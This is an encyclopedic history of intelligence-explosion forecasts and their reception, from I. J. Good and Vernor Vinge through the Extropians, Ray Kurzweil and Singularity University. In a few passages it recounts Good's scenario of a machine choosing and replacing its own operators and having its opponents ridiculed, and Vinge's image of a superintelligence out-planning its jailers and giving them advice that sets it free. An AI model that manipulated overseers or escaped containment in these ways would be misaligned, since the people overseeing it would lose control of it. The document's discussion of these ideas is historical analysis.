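# Institutions and public reception of intelligence-explosion forecasts since the 1990s

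## What an intelligence-explosion forecast claims

An intelligence explosion is a rapid, self-reinforcing rise in machine intelligence that would begin once machines could help design better machines. The British statistician I. J. Good gave the idea its best-known form in the 1960s. Since 1993, writers, research institutes, donors and AI companies have forecast such an explosion, sometimes giving dates. Journalists, scientists and governments have had to decide how seriously to take these forecasts.

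The forecasts share a few terms. Human-level AI, which many writers call artificial general intelligence (AGI), can do most intellectual work about as well as people. Superintelligence is an intellect that greatly exceeds the best humans in nearly every field. Takeoff is the passage from human-level AI to superintelligence, and it is called fast or slow depending on how long it takes. A timeline is a forecast of when AI will reach some stated level. Recursive self-improvement, the supposed cause of the whole process, is a feedback loop in which an AI system improves AI systems, which then make further improvements.

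### Good's argument

Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, needed only a few sentences for the argument. Spelled out, it runs like this:

1. Call a machine ultraintelligent if it can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever".
2. Designing machines is one of those intellectual activities.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines.
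4. There would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, which would leave human intelligence far behind.
5. The first ultraintelligent machine is therefore the last invention that people need ever make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

The first three steps are hard to fault because they more or less follow from the definition. The argument depends almost entirely on the fourth. A machine that can design a better machine might get a large improvement the first time, a smaller one the second time and almost nothing the third, in which case there would be no explosion. Good wrote that the explosion would "unquestionably" follow, but he left a gap in the argument that people have disputed ever since. Gizmodo, in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, called the passage a "simple and elegant proof", which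 overstates what it shows.

Good had made the argument more carefully three years earlier, in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (Good, 1962). He thought that if engineers could build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard, they could build one with the intelligence of a baby at many times the expense, and one with that of the baby Newton for a small percentage more. They would then educate the machine, teach it how it was built and ask it to design a larger and far more economical one. He also saw some of the objections. A selfish machine might not want to design its own replacement, so he proposed letting it improve itself instead, for example by growing larger. Brains above a certain size might have insuperable problems of organisation. Machine intelligence might also have an upper limit, though he thought it "odds on" that it did not.

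In 1962, Good guessed that the first ultraintelligent machine would arrive in 1978. Open Philanthropy (2016), a large funder of AI safety research, transcribes his estimate of its cost as 10^(8.7 ± 1.0) dollars, or roughly $500 million, give or take a factor of ten. By 1965 he said only that such a machine was "more probable than not" within the twentieth century. Both dates passed without one. That counts against Good's forecasts of dates, but not against the five steps, which don't include a date.

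Good's proviso about docility is not always included when the passage is quoted. flyingpenguin's *Good 1964*, a blog post on the paper, reproduces it in full. organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good*, a quotation page, omits it and ends the sentence at "the last invention that man need ever make", so Good's claim reads as unconditional.

Good (1970), in *Some future social repercussions of computers*, took the warning further and proposed an association to deal with the dangers. Muehlhauser (2012), in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, a timeline of early ideas about machine risk, quotes his reasoning that even a small chance of an early ultraintelligent machine was not too soon to consider, because the repercussions would be so enormous, and his hope that people would have thoroughly discussed the implications and safeguards by 1980. Good did not trust people's ability to switch the machine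 off. It could recommend the appointment of its own operators, choose older men who would not worry about losing their jobs, and later replace them with robots. It could also have its opponents ridiculed as "Ludditeniks". Good concluded that people should watch the machine's motivations, as they should with politicians.

Little had come of his forecast by the deadline he set. Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of AI safety* dates the founding of AI safety organisations to the years after 2000, a generation later.

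### The other word, "singularity"

Press reports often use "singularity" and "intelligence explosion" interchangeably, but the terms have different origins. In *John von Neumann* (1958), a memoir of his friend the mathematician, Stanislaw Ulam recalls a conversation about the "ever accelerating progress of technology and changes in the mode of human life". He wrote that these seemed to be heading for "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human life could not go on in its familiar form.

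The only record of the remark is that sentence, which Ulam wrote after von Neumann's death to paraphrase a conversation he does not date. It does not mention machine intelligence. In mathematics, an essential singularity is a point near which a function approaches no single value, finite or infinite. In the next paragraph, Ulam describes von Neumann's habit of making ironic comments on history in mathematical form, so the remark may have been partly a joke.

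Von Neumann came much closer to Good's idea in lectures he gave in 1949, which Muehlhauser quotes. He argued that automata below a critical size can only build simpler automata, while above that size the process "can become explosive", with each automaton producing others more complex than itself. Hardly anyone cites this argument, but his sentence about the singularity became famous. In *Technological Singularity* (1993), the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge adopted "singularity" as the name for the point at which superhuman intelligence forces people to discard their old models of the world.

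In that usage the singularity is a limit on prediction, and the explosion is one process that could bring it about. By August 2026 the distinction had blurred. Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026) defined the singularity as "the moment machines begin accelerating their own evolution". This describes the start of Good's loop and doesn't involve a limit on prediction.

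### Four claims that travel together

A forecast of an intelligence explosion usually combines the claim that human-level AI will arrive with three others, about when it will arrive, how soon superintelligence will follow, and whether the outcome will be good for people.

Three hypothetical colleagues at a software firm could all fairly be called believers in AGI by a newspaper, even though the only forecast they all share is that it will arrive. Ruth is certain that machines will some day match people at most intellectual work, but thinks that anyone who names a decade is guessing. Piet expects this to happen in the 2030s, with superintelligence another fifty years away because the pace of work in laboratories and factories will limit progress. Ines accepts Piet's date for AGI but expects superintelligence two years later, and she rejects the firm's view that the result will be good for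 everybody.

A person could also accept Good's five steps from an ultraintelligent machine to an explosion and still hold that nobody will ever build such a machine, because the steps are conditional on somebody building one. Good guessed separately at whether and when the machine would arrive, and he declined to guess the outcome. In 1959 he had written that the explosion might lead to Utopia or to the extermination of the human race, depending on how the machines handled the problem.

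Some later forecasters kept these claims separate just as carefully. The Singularity Institute, a non-profit founded in 2000 to work on the safety of self-improving AI, was confident that an intelligence explosion would occur but said it did not know exactly when. It also said that predicting whether things would go well or poorly was not its job, because trying to intervene would be pointless if the outcome were already settled. Other forecasters' failed dates therefore do not refute its position.

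### Explosion by level or by pace

The meaning of the phrase has also shifted. In a note to his 1962 essay, Good defined "explosive" in terms of pace, as "far faster than has ever occurred before in any science".

Fifty years later, Muehlhauser (2012), writing with his colleague Anna Salamon, shifted the emphasis. An intelligence explosion required "merely that a program self-improve to vastly outperform humans", a definition that sets a level of performance but no timescale. This allowed them to concede a point about the theory of computation to the computer scientist Drew McDermott and still deny that it weighed against an explosion.

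Recent writing for policy readers again focuses on the speed of progress. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, from the research organisation Forethought, describes AI that can do the work of human researchers and so compresses "decades of scientific, technological and intellectual development into years or months". The next part covers economists, who also work with rates of growth.

The same history can count as an intelligence explosion under one of the two definitions and not the other. If AI systems did ten years of research in one year and then stalled at about the level of a good human scientist, that would be an explosion by pace but not by level. If a program instead took forty years to improve itself far beyond any human, it would meet only the level definition. Whether a forecast came true therefore depends on which definition the forecaster meant.

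### The arithmetic of the loop

A simple example illustrates the argument over Good's fourth step. Suppose the first round of improvement takes twelve months and produces an AI system that does research twice as fast. If each later round needs the same amount of work and doubles the speed again, the second takes six months, the third three, and the fourth one and a half. The total stays below 24 months, however many rounds there are.

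If each improvement doubles the system's speed but the next one is twice as hard to find, every round takes twelve months and ten rounds take ten years. If the next one is three times as hard to find, the first three rounds take 12, 18 and 27 months, so progress slows even though the system keeps getting faster.

In general, let each round multiply research speed by *s* and the difficulty of the next improvement by *d*. Each round then lasts *d/s* times as long as the one before. When *d* is smaller than *s*, and the first round takes *T* months, the total time is finite:

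total time = *T* / (1 − *d/s*)

With *s* = 2 and *d* = 1.5 that comes to 48 months. When *d* equals or exceeds *s*, the total has no limit.

A finite total implies infinitely many rounds, which no physical process can complete, so the system would hit some other limit before that date, whether chips, electricity, or the ceiling that Good considered. The word "steady" also understates the growth, since a system that doubles its research speed every twelve months is about a thousand times faster after ten years.

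Suppose the first round takes twelve months, and one of those months goes on a test that nobody can speed up. Each later round needs the same month of testing, while the remaining work takes half as long as in the round before. The length of a round then approaches one month, so an endless series of rounds no longer fits into a finite time, but the first ten still take only about 32 months. A bottleneck like this rules out an explosion in the mathematical sense, though most people would still experience the progress as one.

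Economists have described the dispute as a contest between "the drag of diminishing returns" and "the push of recursive self-improvement", as World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth* puts it. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, add a second loop to Good's: higher economic output pays for more research. In their model, growth becomes explosive if the two loops together overcome diminishing returns. In a simple simulation calibrated to trends in AI progress, full automation of software research, plus 5% automation in other sectors, produced a singularity within six years. They found that bottlenecks do not prevent this outcome if tasks are automated fast enough. The simulation assumes full automation of software research, so it estimates how quickly a singularity would follow, not whether or when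 that automation will happen.

Observation has not settled the matter either, partly because the loop is hard to see from outside. The total stock of AI chips has doubled every seven months since 2022, according to figures from the research group Epoch AI cited by World Commerce Review. With that much more hardware, AI systems would probably have improved even if they had contributed nothing to their own design, so rapid improvement does not show that *d* is smaller than *s*. *When AI Builds AI*, a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), notes that some observers see researchers' use of AI as the early stages of Good's loop, while others consider it about as momentous as the move from paper to spreadsheets.

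### Where the evidence of reception comes from

There are four kinds of evidence about how outsiders received these forecasts, which is a separate question from whether the forecasts are right. Press coverage is the most plentiful. It preserves the wording that lay readers saw, including any places where separate claims were merged. For example, Axios moved in its opening lines from machines accelerating their own evolution to a transformation "faster than humanity can understand or control", which combines a claim about speed with much of the claim about outcome. But news reports rely heavily on the forecasters' own statements, and a long article may reflect the speaker's fame more than any judgement of the idea.

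Reviews and published critiques are the best evidence of which of the four claims met resistance, because their writers have usually read the work and give reasons. But these pieces are few, and their writers are self-selected.

Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself* reports that the White House's National Security Memorandum on AI and the European Union's AI Act both highlight AI that develops new AI as a key concern. A mention in an official document shows that someone in government got the idea into the text. It is weaker evidence that ministers believe an intelligence explosion is coming, and weaker still that they would spend money because of that belief.

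Only surveys capture the views of people who have never written on the subject, and their value depends on what respondents are asked. A respondent who predicts human-level AI in 2040 has not said what she expects to happen after that.

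## Vernor Vinge's 1993 paper and the Extropians

Vernor Vinge taught mathematics at San Diego State University, specialised in distributed computing and wrote science fiction. In March 1993 he presented a paper at VISION-21, a symposium sponsored by NASA's Lewis Research Center and the Ohio Aerospace Institute. It opened with the forecast that within thirty years people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence, and that the human era would end shortly afterwards. NASA's invitation to give the talk was not an endorsement, but it attached a government agency's name to the forecast. The magazine that printed the paper later that year kept NASA's name at the top.

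### From Omni to NASA to Whole Earth Review

Vinge had been making the claim for a decade. In a 2001 interview quoted in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's *Singularity* entry, he recalled that he first used the term "technological singularity" on a scientific panel in 1982. He then wrote a column of about 900 words on it for the January 1983 issue of the magazine Omni, which he calls his "first in-print fling at the Singularity" in *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*. In the column's best-known passage, he wrote that people would "soon" create intelligences greater than their own, and compared the result to the centre of a black hole. He complained that this made an interstellar future impossible to extrapolate, and that a writer who wanted to set a story more than a century ahead needed a nuclear war in between to hold progress back.

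Ten years later, *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) gave the NASA audience mechanisms, dates and a list of research projects. Vinge proposed chess tournaments open to teams of humans and computers, interfaces that did not tie people to a desk, and low-bandwidth links into the brain, which could also help stroke victims. He called this approach intelligence amplification and thought it was probably an easier way to reach superhuman intelligence than AI. He had hoped it would also be safer, but admitted that some of his suggestions were a little scary.

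Stewart Brand, guest editor of an issue of *Whole Earth Review*, had come across the idea in one of Vinge's novels and asked him for an article. Vinge revised the NASA paper, and it appeared in the Winter 1993 issue as *Technological Singularity*. In his introduction, Brand wrote that he could think of no other technical paper with so many references to science fiction.

The two versions share the same argument, the same dates and the same warning about human extinction. But the magazine shortened "I argue in this paper that we are on the edge of change" to "We are on the edge of change", and dropped the word "largely" from Vinge's statement that his forecast was based on hardware trends. It also cut the abstract, which bluntly announced the end of the human era, and Vinge's assurance that he did not want AI research to be "less funded". Much of this may be ordinary trimming for length, but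 it gave lay readers a slightly more confident argument with a quieter opening.

### Four routes and a date

Vinge listed four ways in which superhuman intelligence could arise:

1. Engineers build computers that are "awake" and superhumanly intelligent.
2. A large computer network "wakes up", together with its users.
3. The interface between a person and a computer becomes so close that the user counts as superhumanly intelligent.
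4. Biologists improve the human brain itself.

Vinge counted the number of possible routes to superhuman intelligence as a reason for confidence, which is only partly right because the first three all depend on better computer hardware and so could fail together.

Vinge expected progress to speed up because of how minds solve problems. Animals adapt roughly as fast as natural selection allows, whereas people can try things out in their heads and solve many problems thousands of times faster. A machine that ran such simulations faster still would speed up progress again, and might create even more intelligent successors in less time. Good had already described this loop, but Vinge thought he had missed its most disturbing consequence, which was that an ultraintelligent machine would no more be humanity's tool than people are the tools of rabbits.

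Vinge did not think that anyone could keep such a machine locked up. He compared it to a prisoner whose jailers think a million times more slowly than he does. The prisoner could plan for a year in about half a minute of the jailers' time, and would eventually find a way to give them helpful advice that also set him free. Vinge thought that strict built-in rules would make the machine less capable, so competitors would prefer unrestricted ones. He also believed that governments could not stop the process, because any country that banned an advance in automation would only ensure that somebody else got it first. He mostly asserted this last point without arguing for it, although everything he wrote about inevitability depends on it.

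Vinge based his thirty-year forecast on the trend in hardware. The writer Charles Platt had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had already been predicting "thirty years" for three decades, so Vinge gave specific dates, saying he would be surprised if the event happened before 2005 or after 2030.

Estimates of the computing power needed to match the brain varied widely. Vinge reported on an August 1992 workshop at Thinking Machines Corporation, a supercomputer maker, where most participants thought that computers would match the brain's raw power in ten to forty years. Some thought the largest machines were already within a factor of a thousand. Others suspected that single neurons do far more computing than people assumed, which could make the gap as large as a factor of ten billion. If hardware doubles every eighteen months, a gap of a thousand takes about ten doublings and closes around 2007,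 while a gap of ten billion takes about 33 and closes around 2042.

The majority's range runs from 2002 to 2032, close to Vinge's own. But Vinge also expected the software to be tricky and to arrive only after hardware had substantially overtaken the brain. This delay should have pushed his latest date well past 2032, but he set it at 2030.

Vinge predicted that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, a period that ended in March 2023. It is hard to know whether they have the means until somebody succeeds. His window for the Singularity itself, 2005 to 2030, is easier to check. The Singularity did not happen before 2005, and in October 2026 people still direct technical progress, so it has not arrived as he described it. The forecast will fail if that is still true at the end of 2030.

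### The Extropy Institute

Some of Vinge's keenest readers were Extropians, a small, mostly American group of programmers, researchers and libertarians. They were transhumanists, meaning they favoured using technology to exceed human biological limits. Their name came from "extropy", which they defined as the opposite of entropy. Max More, an Englishman who had gone to Los Angeles for a doctorate in philosophy, developed the ideas with a friend who called himself Tom Morrow.

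The Extropians published a magazine, *Extropy*, and ran an email list where members argued nightly. The Extropy Institute was an office upstairs in Max More's apartment. In *The Tomorrow People*, a cover story for the British newspaper The Observer, McClellan (1995) counted about 360 paid-up members and another 500 people who followed the list. Max More admitted to him that the institute was barely getting by.

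The Extropy Institute had little money but attracted impressive speakers. According to its *Conferences & Summits*, the roboticist Hans Moravec gave the keynote at its first conference, in 1994, and the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky gave it in 1995. An intelligence explosion was only one of the institute's many interests. The 1994 programme also had talks on the endocrinology of ageing, cryonics (freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them later) and why anyone should respect the law. In 1997 Minsky, the economist Robin Hanson and three others debated whether the arrival of AI would bring "Continuity or Singularity". Vinge spoke in 1999, at a conference mainly about biotechnology.

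By 2001 the intelligence explosion was a central topic at the Extropians' conference. The inventor Ray Kurzweil gave a keynote called "The Singularity Is Near", and Eliezer Yudkowsky sat on a panel about making superintelligence friendly. The sponsors included Kurzweil's website and the Singularity Institute, which Yudkowsky had helped found the year before. Nick Bostrom, later the author of *Superintelligence*, had represented another transhumanist association at the 1999 conference. The Extropians never had the money to fund research on the intelligence explosion, but they gave several of its later forecasters and critics a place to meet.

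### Handshakes and frozen heads

McClellan's story ran on 26 March 1995, under a heading that called the Extropians a "boundlessly optimistic Californian cult". It opens in a Los Angeles apartment, where a young man who calls himself Jay Prime Positive explains what bodies he would like after he has uploaded his mind to a computer. McClellan described the group's T-shirts, its greeting ("Upward and Outward!"), a handshake somewhere between a high five and *Star Trek*, and the members' new names. More had been Max O'Connor, and another member spelled his name Simon! D Levy.

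McClellan reported more argument about cryonics than about anything else. Max More explained at length why freezing a body was no more ghastly than burying or burning it, and McClellan admitted that the calm reasoning drew him in. He also covered More's plan to privatise the air and a member who worked at Apple and modelled lingerie, but he mentioned neither Vinge nor the singularity. He came closest in a line about the belief that computers had started a new stage in human evolution and in a passing reference to Hanson's writing on uploaded minds. He said Hanson's writing made the ground shift beneath him, but he did not say what its argument was.

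McClellan deserves only part of the blame for this. The meeting he attended was about the institute's finances and plans, and the Extropians were more excited about living forever than about how fast machines might improve. He also treated their ideas more generously than the headline did, noting that scientists in respectable laboratories were discussing them too.

A week later, The Ottawa Citizen printed a shorter version, *Up, up and away* (McClellan, 1995). It kept Jay's spare bodies, the low ceiling, the names, the frozen bodies and the lingerie. It left out More's defence that Extropian ideas "don't require any new physics" and that he and his friends merely followed chains of thought further than most people do. That defence was one of the few passages in the original from which a reader could have learned that they had an argument.

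The American magazine Wired had already run a feature, "Meet the Extropians", in October 1994, which also described the handshakes, changed names and cryonics. It treated Vinge differently in a 1995 interview, *Singular Visionary*, in which Kelly introduced him through *True Names*, a 1981 novella about life on computer networks that many internet veterans admired. Elon University's collection of predictions from the period quotes Vinge as saying that "if we ever succeed" in making machines as smart as people, smarter ones would soon follow and the human era would be over. Above the interview, however, Wired dropped the "if" and told readers that he believed machines were "about to rule the human race".

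Science-fiction readers joked about the Singularity. In spring 1994, a writer in the magazine Science Fiction Eye described it as an illness whose sufferers talked excitedly and dismissed genetic engineering as obsolete. A character in a 1998 novel by Ken MacLeod called it "the Rapture for nerds", a phrase the SF Encyclopedia records. Vinge had predicted in 1993 that critics of machine intelligence would have good press for a while, and that the idea would eventually become commonplace. By December 2002 Esquire had printed a short article on it, which a member of one mailing list took as a sign that the idea had reached the general culture. Stross (2002), in *Vinge in Esquire*, replied that Whole Earth Review was planning an entire issue on it.

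### The 1998 debate

The most careful criticism of Vinge in these years came from the Extropians themselves. In 1998 Hanson asked 34 people for written comments. Thirteen replied, Vinge answered them, and an open discussion followed on the Extropians' email list from 6 to 20 September. Hanson (1998) explained in *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* that conversations about the singularity ranged so widely that nobody examined any one part for long. The 34 included Good, Minsky, Moravec and the physicist Freeman Dyson, but none of them replied. Most of those who replied were science-fiction writers or transhumanists.

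Vinge's claim that the world after the singularity would be unknowable drew the most objections. He had compared people trying to understand their successors to goldfish trying to understand people. Hanson answered that goldfish fail because they cannot think abstractly, but people can, and they can keep learning about minds unlike their own. Bostrom pointed out that if nothing could be known about that world, nobody would have a reason to try to make it turn out well.

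Hal Finney, a programmer, took up the comparison with lower animals in a post collected in Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998). He argued that a butterfly knows nothing of human society but avoids large animals, including people, and so predicts successfully in as much detail as it needs. People might be able to predict posthumans in the same limited way. Vinge partly conceded, claiming only that progress would be "qualitatively less understandable" than in the past. Hanson (1998), in *Singularity*, a post to the list, said he was mostly satisfied and turned to the question of speed.

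Hanson read Vinge as claiming that progress speeds up with the speed of the processors doing the thinking, and he raised two objections from history. Progress had accelerated enormously over a hundred thousand years while human brains ran at the same speed, and computers had become vastly faster over the past century without much increase in the rate of progress. Finney replied that computers might still be doing too small a share of the world's thinking for the effect to show. Hanson estimated that even if they one day did most of it, growth at the current pace of computing would mean a doubling about every two years, or roughly 41% a year. That would be astonishing, but much slower than the change Vinge had in mind when he wondered what the world would look like a day or two after the event.

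Hanson thought that the nearest thing to a coherent argument for explosive growth came from Yudkowsky, then a young contributor to the list. Yudkowsky assumed that each doubling of computer speed would be no harder than the last. If computers as capable as people took two years to double that speed, then by the arithmetic given earlier, it would become infinite after four years.

Hanson disputed that assumption. He argued that far more people worked on computer hardware than fifty years earlier, yet the doubling time had not shrunk in proportion, and that nobody would expect it to halve if the number of researchers doubled the next year. He had no figures and asked whether anyone else did. Yudkowsky conceded that the scenario was an illustration, not a plausible situation, but held that once technology improves intelligence, positive feedback will speed things up drastically. Damien Sullivan,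 another member, noted that engineers already used each generation of chips to design the next. He could see why that loop would produce exponential growth, but not why it would produce an explosion.

Hanson made the stronger case in this exchange, because he showed that faster thinking alone does not guarantee faster progress. But his evidence came from a time when people did nearly all the research, so it could not rule out a change once machines did the research.

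Hanson had tried to keep the discussion to Vinge's version of the idea, to avoid "this elephant that becomes all things to all people", as he wrote in a message that Yudkowsky quotes in *Singularity*. Yudkowsky answered that he was asking about Earth's Singularity. Vinge then wrote that his concept consisted of two claims, that superhuman intelligence was plausible and that it would make progress harder to understand. He treated the speed of the change as a matter of scenarios. Hanson gave up because, as far as he could now tell, "singularity" meant only that big changes would come with superhumans, and Vinge would not defend his dramatic opinions about when and how fast.

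Vinge ranked his scenarios, though he called it foolish to bet on them. He put a very sudden takeoff, spread across many small connected systems, first. He ranked no Singularity at all second, because programmers might never learn to manage the complexity of their own software. He had raised a similar possibility in 1993, when he wrote that hardware might level off in the early 2000s if nobody could automate the design work, leaving a golden age that was also the end of progress. In 2007 he gave a talk titled "What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen?" to the Long Now Foundation, a group that promotes long-term thinking.

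## Ray Kurzweil and Singularity University

The inventor Ray Kurzweil brought the forecast to a much larger public than Vinge had reached. He had built the first machine that read print aloud for blind people and made several fortunes as an engineer, and in 1999 President Clinton awarded him the National Medal of Technology. His book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* became a best-seller that year. *Kurzweil's law* (2001), a short profile, credits the book with reviving a debate about machine intelligence that had long languished. *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) was another best-seller. Kurzweil also made his case in Scientific American and in *Reinventing humanity*, an article in The Futurist, which published several replies.

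Vinge had predicted the end of the human era, but Kurzweil told his audience that humans would merge with machines and that many people already alive might never have to die.

### The law of accelerating returns

Kurzweil based his forecast on what he called the law of accelerating returns. Kurzweil (2001), in *the Law of Accelerating Returns*, argued for it roughly like this:

1. An evolutionary process uses the best methods from one stage to create the next, so it speeds up. Kurzweil counts both biological evolution and technology as processes of this kind.
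2. As a technology becomes more cost-effective, people put more resources into it, so the rate of growth itself grows.
3. Any particular method, such as shrinking the transistors on a chip, eventually exhausts its potential.
4. A new method then takes over, and growth continues.

Kurzweil's main evidence was a chart of 49 twentieth-century calculators and computers, showing how much computing speed $1,000 would buy. The points curved upwards on a logarithmic scale, where steady exponential growth makes a straight line. Speed per dollar had doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years until 1966, and every year by the time he wrote. Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, covered only the latest of five technologies on the chart. He expected it to end by 2019 and something else to replace it.

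The four earlier transitions are fair evidence that progress in computing does not depend on a single technology. They do not show that a replacement will always be ready, as the forecast requires.

Kurzweil then extended the argument from computers to technology in general. He estimated that the overall rate of progress doubles every decade, so the twenty-first century would bring about 20,000 years of progress at the year-2000 rate. That figure counts each decade at the speed it reaches by its end, which gives 20 years' worth of progress in the first decade, 40 in the second and 10,240 in the tenth. If the speed rises smoothly within each decade, the total is closer to 15,000. The larger problem is that nobody knows how to measure a year of progress in the way that anyone can check how much computing $1,000 buys, so the doubling depends on which inventions one counts and how important one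 thinks they were.

### 2029 and 2045

Kurzweil predicted that a computer would pass the Turing test by 2029 and that the Singularity would follow in 2045. Passing the test means that people conversing with the computer could not tell it from a human. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), a critical account of his work, quotes him as saying that AI will by 2029 "do everything that any human being can do", which is a stronger claim because a machine could pass the test and still fall well short of that.

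AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* (2015) reconstructs how the book arrives at 2045. In the early 2030s, $1,000 would buy 10^17 computations per second. The world would spend about $10^12 a year on computing, so each year's new machines would add 10^26 computations per second, which is Kurzweil's estimate for all living human brains together. By the mid-2040s, $1,000 would buy 10^26 computations per second, and a year's new machines would come to

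(10^12 / 10^3) × 10^26 = 10^35,

or a billion times the total for human brains. Kurzweil judged that the change in the early 2030s would not be profound enough to count as the Singularity, and that this one would.

He gave no clear reason for setting the threshold at a billion. AI Impacts points out that it is hard to see why machines that matched all of humanity's brainpower every year would leave society more or less intact until the mid-2040s. The calculation also requires hardware to go from 10^17 to 10^26 in some fifteen years. That takes about thirty doublings, or one every six months, which is twice as fast as the yearly doubling Kurzweil reported in 2001. With yearly doubling, hardware would reach the same level in the 2060s.

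Kurzweil gave much less attention to software than to hardware. He accepted that hardware alone would not be enough, and expected engineers to learn how to build the software by reverse-engineering the brain. He argued that the resolution of brain scans was doubling every year and that working models followed soon after the data. But a sharper scan does not explain how the brain works, and he never showed that engineers would understand it by 2029.

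Kurzweil kept both dates, 2029 for the Turing test and 2045 for the Singularity, in *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024). He told Science Friday that the Turing test would probably be passed before 2029, but that he was sticking with 2045. Nautilus found his tone and expectations little changed in twenty years. Kurzweil deserves some credit for keeping dates that people can check, since Good had quietly loosened his own within three years. The statistician Donoho (2023) confuses the two dates in *Data Science at the Singularity*, which credits Kurzweil with planting the idea of the Singularity in the minds of intellectuals but gives his date for it as around 2030.

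### A smooth curve and a sudden loop

Good's intelligence explosion begins when a machine first becomes better than people at designing machines, and technology might have been advancing slowly until then. Kurzweil's acceleration began with the first living cells and continues through the wheel, the vacuum tube and human-level AI without a jump. He wrote that growth rates "remain finite, albeit extraordinarily large", and that the Singularity looks like a break only to people with unenhanced brains. Vinge's claim that nobody can see past the Singularity did not persuade him.

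Kurzweil used a version of Good's loop. He imagined a thousand scientists, each a thousand times more intelligent than today's and thinking a thousand times faster. They would first make themselves even more intelligent, until they made a century of progress in an hour. But these scientists are enhanced humans, and their work continues an existing trend.

A general slowdown in technology before 2029 would be evidence against Kurzweil's law but would hardly affect Good's argument, which doesn't rest on any claim about history. The danger also differs. Kurzweil's sixteen years between human-level AI and the Singularity would leave people some time to react, and if they merge with the machines, there is no separate ultraintelligent machine to keep docile. Good's loop might allow far less time. *The Singularity Wars*, an essay on the movement's organisations, divides the movement's two best-known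 figures along this line, with Yudkowsky favouring the intelligence explosion and Kurzweil "Accelerating Change".

### Bill Joy and relinquishment

In April 2000, Wired ran a cover story called "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us" by Bill Joy, co-founder and chief scientist of the computer maker Sun Microsystems. Joy warned that robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology could make humans an endangered species (Dixon, 2000, *Manifest Technology*). He proposed "relinquishment", meaning that researchers should give up work on technologies that can copy themselves, such as microscopic robots.

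Joy and Kurzweil often appeared together as the pessimist and the optimist, but they agreed about what was coming. Kurzweil wrote that he usually ended up defending Joy's claims about what was feasible. When a Nobel laureate on one panel said that self-replicating nanomachines were a hundred years away, Kurzweil answered that a hundred years of progress at the current rate would take only 25 calendar years.

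Kurzweil and Joy disagreed about what to do. In *Promise and Peril* (2000), Kurzweil argued that the technologies were inevitable and called for ethical guidelines and responsible oversight. He told Time (2011) that a ban would take a "totalitarian system" to enforce and would drive the work underground, out of reach of the responsible scientists who might develop defences. *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future* (2000), a harsher reply on the Extropians' website, accused Joy of a "public show of ignorance" about earlier thinking on the subject.

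Kurzweil's objection to a ban is serious, but it also weakens his case for guidelines, because people who would ignore a ban are unlikely to follow them. Joy's case did not depend on an intelligence explosion, since a machine that copies itself without limit could be a disaster even if it were stupid.

### The university

Kurzweil co-founded Singularity University in 2008 with Peter Diamandis, who had created the X Prize for private spaceflight. It opened on a NASA campus in California, and the chief scientist of NASA's Ames Research Center signed up as a faculty adviser. *Merely Human?* (Vance, 2010), an article in The New York Times, reports that Google gave $250,000 and also mentions personal donations of $100,000. Vint Cerf, one of the internet's designers, told the Mail & Guardian that he got involved because Google's co-founder Larry Page was so enthusiastic.

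Singularity University charged $15,000 for a nine-day executive course and $25,000 for a longer programme. *The School of Future Knocks*, a report from around the launch, found plenty of demand from executives and graduate students, who applied from more than 60 countries. The university's pitch to businesses was that somebody had to start asking how accelerating technologies would affect their companies if their chief executives weren't. The technology analyst Peter Glaskowsky predicted "a painful muddle of science and science fiction".

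According to *The Singularity Wars*, Singularity University mostly taught "whizzy next-gen technology" and spent little time on the Singularity, the transformation that Kurzweil expected in the 2040s. A commenter replied that the university would dispute this, because it prepared people for accelerating change, which was what Kurzweil meant by "the Singularity". Either way, an executive who paid $15,000 got an introduction to new technology and some useful contacts, and may have had no opinion on whether the Singularity would arrive in 2045. The fees are therefore evidence of demand for Kurzweil's optimism, but only weak evidence that the buyers believed his forecast.

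### Two big articles

The Times article appeared in June 2010 on the front page of the business section. It opens by describing how Google's other co-founder, Sergey Brin, "became part man and part machine" in front of about 40 people on the executive course. The phrase referred to a robot carrying a screen with Brin's face on it, which he steered from a computer miles away.

Vance quoted Jonathan Huebner, a critic of Kurzweil's curves. *The Singularity* (Bownds, 2010) reproduces the passage, in which Huebner calculates that innovations per head of world population peaked in 1873. This weakens Kurzweil's case less than it may seem, since total innovation can keep rising while innovation per head falls. Huebner's result fits Hanson's 1998 point that adding researchers had not sped up progress in proportion.

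Readers disagreed about how favorable the article was. Reason's *The Singularity Goes Mainstream* called it fairly respectful. The New Atlantis called it credulous and quoted the science writer John Horgan, who had described it as an "enormous puff piece". The university found it "factually accurate" but too narrow. In *The New York Times explained*, a post on the university's blog, Ismael (2010) wrote that the university's main purpose was to apply accelerating technologies to global problems.

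Eight months later Time put Kurzweil's forecast on its cover, under the headline "2045: The Year Man Becomes Immortal". Lev Grossman's article began with Kurzweil as a teenager on a 1965 game show, playing a piano piece that his home-made computer had composed. Grossman told readers to suppress their "intellectual gag reflex" because the Singularity was "a serious hypothesis about the future of life on Earth", not a fringe idea. He quoted Good's argument but left out the proviso about control.

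To show that people took the Singularity seriously, Grossman wrote that they were spending a lot of money trying to understand it. His example was Singularity University, which NASA hosted and Google backed as a founding sponsor, although most of that money paid for courses on other subjects.

Grossman also reported objections. Some people saw the Singularity as a Silicon Valley version of the Rapture, the belief of some Christians that God will lift the faithful up to heaven. The biologist Dennis Bray argued that living cells can take on vastly more states than electronic parts. Grossman thought that most serious critics doubted whether a computer could be truly intelligent. He did not report the view of people such as Hanson, who accepted that machines could be intelligent but doubted that runaway progress would follow.

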